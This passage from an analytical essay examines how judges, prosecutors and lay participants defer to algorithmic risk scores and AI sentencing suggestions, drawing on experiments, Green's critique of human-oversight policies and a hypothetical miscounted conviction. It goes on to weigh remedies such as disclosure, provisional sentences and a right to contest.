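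The sentencing result, the most relevant one here, suggests that a score may have the most influence when a person passes it on. If a probation officer recommends a sentence because of the score, the judge may give that recommendation the extra weight that participants gave to an experienced officer. A lawyer who challenges the software but not the officer's advice could miss the more influential of the two.

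Judges were only one of five occupational groups in the sample, so these results do not show how judges in particular respond. Kennedy and colleagues also could not restrict the sample to people who practise criminal law. Participants had probably never encountered software that suggests a sentence, so the third experiment measures a first reaction.

A score may also reach the judge through the prosecutor. Ramos Maqueda (2025), in *Algorithms and Legal Decisions*, registered an experiment with the Czech public prosecutor's office, which planned to invite all 1,250 active prosecutors and 80 trainees to recommend sentences in two theft cases. One group would see no risk score, a second would see a score and be told that only prosecutors could see it, and a third would see a score and be told that the judge could see it too. The second and third groups would have the same information, so if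 the third followed the score more closely, a likely reason would be fear of having to explain a disagreement. The registry entry gives an expected sample of only 200 to 250 completed surveys and lists no results.

### Members of the public, and when they see the advice

Earlier experiments used lay participants and usually asked them to predict behaviour, not to choose a punishment. In a 2019 study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, saw a computer program's prediction, and then predicted again. They also learned that the program was right 68% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases.

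That figure may understate the advice's influence, because participants had no reason to change a first prediction that already matched the program's. For example, if participants disagreed with the program in 30 cases out of 100 and changed seven predictions, all towards the program's, they would have given way in nearly a quarter of the disagreements.

Green and Chen's experiments from the same year produced more varied results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants who received algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice also made them less likely to wrongly label defendants as dangerous, whether black or white. Among high-risk defendants, however, its effect differed by race. Participants followed the algorithm more readily when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low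 risk, according to Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Virginia's judges similarly followed recommendations of leniency more often for white defendants. Plea offers and unrecorded facts could also explain such gaps in real sentencing records, so the experiment strengthens the case that selective trust in the tool contributes to them.

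In 2021 Green and Chen moved from studying predictions to studying decisions. GovTech's *Risk Assessment Algorithms Can Unfairly Impact Court Decisions* reported that their results suggested seeing a risk score prompts people to give risk more priority than they otherwise would, possibly without realising it. Skeem and colleagues proposed the same mechanism for judges. Even a perfectly accurate score could therefore make a sentence harsher by changing what the judge is trying to achieve, and a defendant who checked every entry would find nothing to correct.

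Deference does harm when the advice is wrong, but none of these studies was mainly about wrong advice. Agudo and colleagues designed their experiment around it. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge the guilt of three defendants, accused of homicide, threats and trespassing. For each case, participants read seven witness statements, five pointing clearly to one verdict and two leaning towards it. They also received an incorrect assessment, supposedly from an AI system. About half saw the assessment before giving their own judgment, and the rest gave their judgment first.

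Participants judged less accurately when they saw the wrong assessment first. A second experiment, whose plan the researchers had published in advance, supported this conclusion. Some participants followed the advice even though the witness statements they had contained evidence of the error. This is much stronger evidence of deference than a high agreement rate.

Agudo and colleagues modelled the task on RisCanvi, a tool that estimates reoffending risk for prisoners in Catalonia. The official sees the tool's rating and presses a button to confirm or modify it, without first recording a view of the case. Officials disagree with the rating only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. Agudo and colleagues treat this as a sign of excessive compliance. It may be, but the 3.2% covers ratings at every level, and officials may have had good reason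 to agree with most of the low ones, so the experiment is better evidence than this statistic.

A court could apply the finding with little effort by having the judge write down a provisional sentence before opening the recommendation. The defendant would then have a record of what the recommendation changed, which was missing in the Indiana and Wisconsin appeals. Judges who have already committed to a sentence might also ignore good advice, and Agudo and colleagues think that deciding first helps explain why Grgić-Hlača's participants so rarely changed their minds. But in another of Green and Chen's 2019 experiments, people who predicted both before and after seeing the algorithm's assessment were more accurate than those who saw it before making any prediction or never saw it. So the loss of good advice need not outweigh the protection against bad advice, at least for predictions.

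Researchers disagree about how far these findings apply to judges. Agudo and colleagues justify using lay participants by citing earlier work, including Green and Chen's, that found no difference between laypeople and professionals. Kennedy and colleagues argue that the two groups differ considerably in education, training and experience, so findings about one may not apply to the other. The dice studies support the first view, because legal experience did not protect participants from the influence of the number rolled, but those studies did not test predictions of risk.

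### Telling people that the tool may be biased

Wisconsin responded to an unreliable score with written cautions. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tests something similar in an experiment with 48 lay participants who decided whether to grant parole. Each participant made decisions without advice, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was between ethnic groups. The researchers rotated the order of these conditions so that practice would not favour one of them.

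The cases came from the COMPAS data that ProPublica had collected in Florida. Black and white defendants in those data have different criminal records on average, so a participant who treated them differently might only be responding to the records. Daish and colleagues therefore copied each criminal history and assigned it equally to black and white men and women, so any racial gap in the decisions had to come from the participants or the advice. The researchers also balanced the recommendations so that the advice did not favour either group.

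With the charts, participants' decisions showed significantly less bias by sex and ethnicity than their decisions without any AI. The paper's title is based on that comparison, but participants had gained both balanced advice and an explanation. Comparing the two AI conditions isolates the effect of the explanation, and there the improvement in fairness was only marginal. The bias figures in the charts also came from a random number generator, not a real system, so the experiment measures how people react to being told that a tool is biased, not whether they can use accurate information about it.

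That leaves modest reason to hope that a specific warning helps. Wisconsin's cautions contain no chart or figure, and judges read them in a report that may be many pages long, so their effect could easily be smaller.

### Language models in the experiments

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which researchers show judges, prosecutors or law students a sentence suggested by a language model and measure how the participants' own sentences change. Three recent studies come close.

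In the largest experiment, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani statutes and judgments, with training in its use. The second received JudgeGPT but only a general course on technology and law, and the third received the course without JudgeGPT. In districts with a typical number of judges in the first group, courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Judges used the tool mainly for legal research and drafting, so the trial does not measure how much they defer to a recommended punishment.

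Mehmood and colleagues report that quality did not suffer, based partly on a slight fall in appeals. That offers little reassurance to criminal defendants, because a defendant who does not know what the judge asked the software, or what it returned, has little to appeal about. The more useful finding is that trained judges asked for more help with improving and summarising text and posed fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers take longer to check. Training therefore changed how judges relied on the tool, which should give some hope to courts that have offered little training, such as Virginia's.

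*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than a typical judge's sentence was. The abstract concludes that properly prompted models can be more accurate, but a consistent program will almost automatically be more accurate than individual judges if accuracy means closeness to the judges' average. If three judges give 4, 6 and 8 years, their sentences differ from the 6-year average by a mean of 16 months. A program that always answers 6.5 years, whatever the facts of the case, differs by only 6 months. No judge saw a model's answer. If courts did show judges such answers, sentences would probably cluster around them because of anchoring. This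 would reduce disparities, but a mistake in the model would affect every judge in the same direction.

In the third study, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. People generally see machine judging as less fair than human judging, and the researchers tested whether giving a human the final say closes the gap. A court can learn from these experiments whether review makes a sentence more acceptable to the public, but a judge who approved every recommendation without reading it could get the same benefit if nobody found out.

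### What a written case leaves out

Experiments isolate the effect of a recommendation by removing almost everything else that happens in court. Some of what they remove would probably strengthen the recommendation's influence, and some would weaken it.

Time pressure should strengthen the tendency to follow a recommendation. Participants in an online study can reread the case, whereas American bail hearings last two to five minutes, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), and large urban courts often have more cases than they can manage. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) points out that most research on judges treats this tendency as a fixed trait of each judge or a result of what that judge privately knows. If it depends on how many cases are left in the day, a judge who shows independence in a vignette may show much less late in a busy day.

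A real defendant and a full file should weaken the effect of a recommendation, because the judge has more information to weigh against the score. But a full file also contains distractions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that laboratory participants receive only consistent and relevant facts, while judges must also read police reports, victim statements and unstructured clinical assessments. Participants in one well-known study also learned after each prediction whether they were right. Judges rarely find out that quickly, if at all, and studies without this feedback reported much lower accuracy.

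Participants also have a simpler aim. Many laboratory studies pay people for accurate predictions, measured by the Brier score:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the person reoffends and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A participant who states a 70% chance scores 0.09 if the person reoffends and 0.49 if not. No such formula exists for judging whether a sentence is just. A participant paid for accurate predictions has a good reason to follow an accurate tool, but a judge who cares mainly about proportionate sentences may not.

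No one criticises a participant in a vignette experiment if the imaginary defendant commits another crime. Albright's work on bail in Kentucky suggests that judges value a recommendation partly as protection from blame. Participants lack that motive, so vignettes may understate how readily real judges follow an official recommendation of leniency or a warning of high risk.

None of these experiments tests a defence objection to a score or a suggested sentence, which is their most important omission. Researchers have varied the defendant's wealth and race, and the source, timing and explanation of the advice, but participants never hear from the defendant.

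The missing experiment would not be hard to design. All the judges would receive the same recommendation, and the researchers would assign some of them a sound objection, such as proof that a conviction belongs to someone else, and others an objection that the file plainly contradicts. A third group would receive no objection, for comparison. The useful result would be a subtraction:

response to the merits = reduction after a sound objection − reduction after an unfounded one

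If judges cut the sentence by three months whether the objection is sound or unfounded, they are responding to the fact that a lawyer complained. If they make that cut only after the sound objection, they have checked the recommendation against the file. Judges who make no cut after either objection are deferring to the recommendation or had good reasons for the sentence that did not depend on it. The researchers could tell these apart by adding a group that never saw the recommendation.

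In one field experiment, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues gave public defenders software that predicted the sentence a client was likely to receive. The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, but they used the software so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentencing. Defence lawyers who are given the weights behind a risk score could likewise leave them unused if they have no time to recalculate the score.

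## Whether a judge's discretion makes up for a faulty recommendation

Courts and legislatures that permit risk scores and suggested sentences generally accept that the tools make mistakes. They permit them anyway because a judge makes the final decision. The supreme courts of Wisconsin and Indiana reasoned this way, and Malaysia's judiciary gave the same answer to the lawyers who objected in Sabah. The argument depends on four premises:

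1. The judge understands the tool's limits.
2. The judge weighs the output instead of adopting it.
3. The defendant can put contrary information before the judge.
4. An appeal court can find and correct an error.

These protections can partly make up for one another's failings. A judge who knows no statistics can still strike out another person's conviction that was listed by mistake. But the protections also tend to fail together, as when a vendor keeps its formula secret. The judge then cannot learn the formula's weaknesses, the defendant cannot show how an error affected the score, and an appeal court has little to check.

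### How well the premises hold

Judges often know little about the tools. Virginia's judges received almost no training in the state's form, and some Pennsylvania judges first noticed their tool when a researcher asked about it. A judge can also use a form for years without learning how often it is wrong. Wisconsin's written warnings are meant to fill that gap, but they don't specify how far judges should discount a score.

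The second premise has more support, because judges do not adopt every recommendation. Virginia's judges refused more than half of the recommendations for diversion, and the Dane County court went against the tool in about a quarter of the cases where it saw the printout. But a judge can reject a recommendation without weighing it, and a list of reasons in a transcript is poor evidence that the judge weighed them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment on bail in which a simple rule using two factors best explained 75.5% of participants' decisions. A later study found a similar pattern in the records of two British courts. A judge may therefore cite the offence, the criminal record, the family and the score, and sincerely believe they all mattered, when only one or two determined the sentence.

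Cases in which the recommendation is wrong are the best test of whether a judge's discretion makes up for it. Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied miscalculated guideline ranges that judges were free to reject. Sentences still moved with the miscalculated ranges, so the judges did not fully correct for the errors.

Federal Rule 32 lets defendants supply contrary information by objecting to errors and omissions, but they can have trouble finding out what to contradict. Walls had to win an appeal before he could see his answers and points, and Loomis never saw the weights. In Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society of New York City describes regularly seeing defendants go without information they could use in cross-examination because it is a trade secret. This is one lawyer's experience with many kinds of computer evidence, so it does not show how often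 the problem arises at sentencing. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which covers government decisions about individuals more generally, stresses that the Supreme Court requires notice people can understand. A defendant whose report gives only the word "High" cannot tell from it what to dispute.

Appeals are the least reliable protection. Iowa's supreme court would not rule on due process claims that defendants had not raised at sentencing, and Wisconsin's supreme court accepted the sentencing judge's later statement that the score had made no difference. If a defendant could not see an error before sentencing, it will usually stay hidden.

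### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that governments rely on people to oversee algorithms even though people have not shown they can do so. Green, who also ran the experiments with Chen described earlier, collected 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals from around the world and sorted them by the kind of human oversight they call for.

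| Requirement | Number of policies | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| No decision made "solely" by automated means | 20 | Any nominal human involvement satisfies it, and most high-stakes decisions already have some. |
| Human discretion over the output | 14 | People are bad at judging which outputs to reject. |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | No policy defines the term, and the features they associate with it either do not improve decisions or are very hard to achieve. |

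All ten documents on American risk tools in criminal justice and child welfare emphasise discretion. They include *Loomis* and *Malenchik*. In *Malenchik*, the Indiana court deferred to the "sound discernment and discretion of trial judges."

Green's first criticism rests on evidence that people who use automated systems miss problems when the system gives no alert, and follow wrong advice even when other information contradicts it. London police officers, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. When people do reject an algorithm's advice, the advice they reject is often correct. Explanations can increase their trust in a recommendation even when it is incorrect, and training reduces over-reliance without eliminating it. Green also sees a paradox in an agency adopting a tool because it predicts better than the staff, then asking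 the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

The second criticism is that the promise of human review makes a flawed tool look safe to adopt. In *Loomis*, the court doubted the accuracy of COMPAS and worried about due process, but relied on the judge's discretion to address these concerns. Green thinks it should have asked whether sentencing judges ought to receive the scores at all. He also finds a contradiction in the ruling. The court hoped that risk scores would improve sentencing, yet it upheld Loomis's sentence because the score had not changed it. Scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so courts have no reason to use them if they may not change any.

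Human review also shifts blame to the people who use the system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers who had used the system. Green considers the people who chose it more responsible. Similarly, an appeal court that asks only whether the sentencing judge used discretion properly does not examine what the vendor and the agency did.

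The second criticism is the stronger one for courts because it does not depend entirely on the first. Even a judge who caught every error would lend respectability to a tool that was unjust for some other reason. Green supports this criticism with examples but does not measure how many tools governments would have rejected if they could not promise human review.

His empirical claim is broader than the current evidence on judges supports. Much of that evidence comes from people making predictions, often members of the public, and a sentencing judge can have good reasons to depart from an accurate prediction. Virginia's judges were lenient with young defendants, probably because they thought them less to blame. In Dane County, the judge's departures spared many defendants unnecessary cash bail. That result also counts against the claim in Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision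 does you wrong* that adding human review to even a simple tool tends to produce more mistakes.

### The evidence that judges do not over-rely on the tools

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the best reply to Green. They conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. Judges frequently depart from recommendations. The Dane County trial found no significant change in errors, and Virginia's form seems to have lost influence over time, when it would have gained influence if judges were becoming more dependent on it.

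A study of 62 bail judges by Angelova and colleagues found that some made better decisions than the algorithm would have. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult, information the researchers had to collect separately from case reports. Judges who did worse than the algorithm more often jailed defendants with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. A judge's discretion can therefore correct a tool's errors, but defendants usually cannot choose which judge hears their case.

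In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make a strong case that judges do not rubber-stamp recommendations, but a much weaker one that judges catch faulty recommendations. The null result from Dane County concerns mistakes about who would commit a new crime. The printout still changed decisions, most clearly for defendants with a high score for new crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi do not discuss Albright's study of Kentucky, where a recommendation had a much larger effect. They list the research on miscalculated guidelines as evidence of anchoring in human judges, so they do not use it in reaching their conclusion about over-reliance.

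"Modest" is also a generous summary of one of their sources, Viljoen and colleagues' meta-analysis of 22 observational studies. It linked risk tools to lower incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If half of a group of defendants would otherwise go to jail or prison, that ratio implies that about 39% would do so with the tool. This would be a large effect, but it is doubtful because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

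Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that their search was not systematic and that most of the research comes from the United States. They also say the evidence is not enough to tell whether different technology would have a different effect. Judges may find it easy to ignore a nine-item checklist, but that is weak evidence of how they would treat software that drafts a persuasive explanation for a suggested term.

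### Judges who ignore the tool and the defendant

Even if every judge readily departed from the software's recommendations, defendants might still have no effective way to challenge them. The Virginia judge least likely to divert low-risk defendants in 2016 gave only 7% of them an alternative sentence, and so departed from 93% of the form's recommendations for diversion. By the usual measure, this judge was extremely independent of the tool, yet a defendant with a low score, a place in treatment and a good lawyer was still very likely to go to jail or prison. The judge may have had few eligible cases, or good reasons in each, but the departure rate does not show whether the judge considered anyone's arguments.

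A judge can prevent a wrong score from doing harm by giving it no weight, but the error behind the score often appears elsewhere in the file. A judge who never looks at the risk form may still read the criminal history and count someone else's conviction against the defendant. If judges habitually disregard the tool, defendants also lose the benefit of favourable scores.

A court can therefore pass a test for deference and still fail defendants who prove something that matters.

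### One wrong conviction under three sets of rules

In a hypothetical case, a man called Barker pleads guilty to theft in a state whose risk form recommends diversion at nine points or fewer. His true score is eight, but the database wrongly attributes to him a burglary for which another man with the same name served a jail term. The form adds one point for the conviction and two for the jail term, so Barker scores 11, two points over the cut-off.

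Suppose first that the state discloses only the score. The presentence report lists the burglary in Barker's criminal history, so he may notice it, and the judge may agree to strike it. But his lawyer does not know that the burglary produced three of the points, and nobody reruns the form. The judge then sentences him with a corrected criminal history but the same wrong recommendation. If Barker misses the entry or his lawyer stays silent, an appeal court that follows Iowa's rule may never consider the error.

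If the state discloses the completed form and the points for each answer, the lawyer can calculate the right score, but she still has to find both effects of the error. If she removes only the conviction, the score falls to 10, still above the cut-off, and she may conclude that the mistake made no difference. Suppose she finds both and brings a certified court record. The judge hears her out, says the sentence would be the same either way, and imposes ten months in jail. Federal Rule 32 permits a judge to leave a dispute undecided on that ground. The form in the file still shows 11, and on appeal Barker faces the same difficulty as Loomis, because the judge has said the score did not matter.

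If the law also requires a ruling on the objection and a recalculation, the judge has to decide whether the burglary is Barker's. Once she finds that it is not, the probation officer reruns the whole form, which removes the points for the jail term even if the lawyer overlooked them. The score becomes eight, and the form recommends diversion. The judge can still choose jail, but only by rejecting a recommendation in Barker's favour. On appeal, the court can examine her finding of fact and both scores.

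Barker might well receive the same sentence. If he resembled the Virginia defendants close to the cut-off, moving below it would reduce his chance of incarceration by about six percentage points. Removing the burglary from his record could help him further, whatever the form recommends. The duty to recalculate would not help a defendant who complains that the form predicts poorly or leaves out a treatment programme he has completed. He would need the judge to rule on that objection separately.

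### What a right to contest should specify

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that the United States should give people an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. They classify such rights along two axes, which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) explains in detail. The first distinguishes a contestation rule, which fixes the notice, deadlines and form of a challenge in advance, from a contestation standard, which "merely states that there is a right to contest" and leaves the procedure to later decision-makers. The second distinguishes a procedural right, which covers only the process, from a substantive right, which also specifies the grounds on which a challenge can succeed.

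Federal Rule 32 is mainly procedural. It sets deadlines and requires the judge to deal with disputes, but does not give a defendant a right to a score that predicts well. Virginia's 2025 statute offers less than a contestation standard because it only preserves objections that other laws allow. The duty that helped Barker combines a procedural rule with a substantive ground, which is that the state may not use a score based on false facts. *Townsend* provides part of that ground but does not require anyone to recalculate the score.

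A fixed rule suits errors like Barker's, because the judge can settle them from a court record, but it suits arguments about relevance less well. If a statute lists the permitted objections, the list may leave out a lawyer's argument that a high "need" rating is no reason for prison. A broad standard would let the lawyer make that argument, but it would also let an unwilling judge reject it in one line.

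Green criticizes the right to request human review after an automated decision because it puts the burden on the person the decision has harmed, who may lack the money or knowledge to use it. The same criticism applies to the rights discussed here. Kaminski and Urban propose the individual right in addition to regulation of whole systems, which seems the better answer. Barker is the person most likely to know that he never committed the burglary, and no audit of average accuracy would have found that error. But only a study of many defendants could show that the form predicts poorly. The law can also reduce the burden on the individual, as Kansas already does for criminal history by requiring the state to prove a conviction that the defendant disputes in writing.

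### Remedies that need little money

Full disclosure of inputs and points lets the defendant and the lawyer check the form before the hearing. This costs almost nothing for a public checklist like Virginia's, but for a commercial product the state may have to renegotiate its contract or choose another tool. No study described here has measured whether disclosure changes sentences. Green reports that transparency can make people worse at detecting a model's errors, but he is describing people who use a model to make decisions. His finding may not apply to a defence lawyer, who is looking for a mistake and whose client benefits if she finds one.

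A judge could also write down a provisional sentence before seeing the output. Green considers this kind of prompt promising, and Agudo and colleagues' experiments support it, but neither tested it on real sentences. It takes the judge a few minutes, but someone must first remove the score and any advice based on it from the presentence report. That would be awkward in Michigan, where the report pairs each COMPAS need with a proposed form of supervision. A provisional sentence would not have protected Barker from the burglary falsely listed in his criminal history, because the judge would have read it there and counted it from the start.

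Judges should record their reasons for following a recommendation as well as for departing from one. If only departures need an explanation, agreeing becomes easier, which may be part of why Kentucky's recommendations had such a large effect. Virginia's abandoned draft would have required reasons either way. About 7,400 Virginia defendants had a risk form on file in 2016. One judge estimated that an explanation would take three to ten minutes, so giving reasons in every case would take each of the state's 161 felony judges roughly two to eight hours a year. Most of the judges surveyed predicted that a narrower requirement would increase the use of alternatives. However, judges could use stock phrases, as Kentucky's did with "flight risk," though that would be harder if they had to answer the defence's actual objection.

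### Remedies that need more money or time

Defence experts could recalculate a checklist or test whether a tool predicts well. Recalculating requires the scoring rules and some training, so a paralegal could do it. Stone's lawyer needed that help in Kansas. Testing requires a statistician and data on many defendants, but a statewide defence office could pay for the work once and share it with every lawyer. There is little evidence that experts change sentences, and Loomis's expert testified only after the judge had sentenced him.

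Green would make agencies test judges and the tool together before adopting it. Researchers would start with members of the public in a laboratory, then test practitioners, and keep monitoring once the tool was in use. The agency would publish its case for adoption, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology. Green thinks that decisions requiring a lot of discretion should stay mainly human even when the tool is trustworthy, and that courts should admit the tool only if research shows that it helps. Sentencing is one of those decisions. If the tool is not trustworthy, he would not allow it at all.

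This remedy has better evidence than the others, because the Dane County trial showed that a court can carry out such a test. The main drawback is delay. The county enrolled cases for about two and a half years and received the summary of results four years after that. Waiting can also do harm, because judges make mistakes without a tool too. In one study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, bail judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. A laboratory study would be faster and could also test how judges respond to a defence objection, which the Dane County trial did not test.

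Virginia could publish data on departures with little extra work, because the commission already collects the forms. Green recommends tracking departures to check for racial disparities, and researchers using such records found one in Virginia. But publication might also lead judges to follow a "high risk" rating to avoid blame, since a newspaper could look up every judge who had rejected one. Publishing figures by court instead of by judge would reduce that pressure but hide the differences between judges that matter to defendants. Neither version could be used to study the right to challenge unless clerks also recorded whether the defence objected, how the judge ruled, and the score and recommendation before and after any correction.
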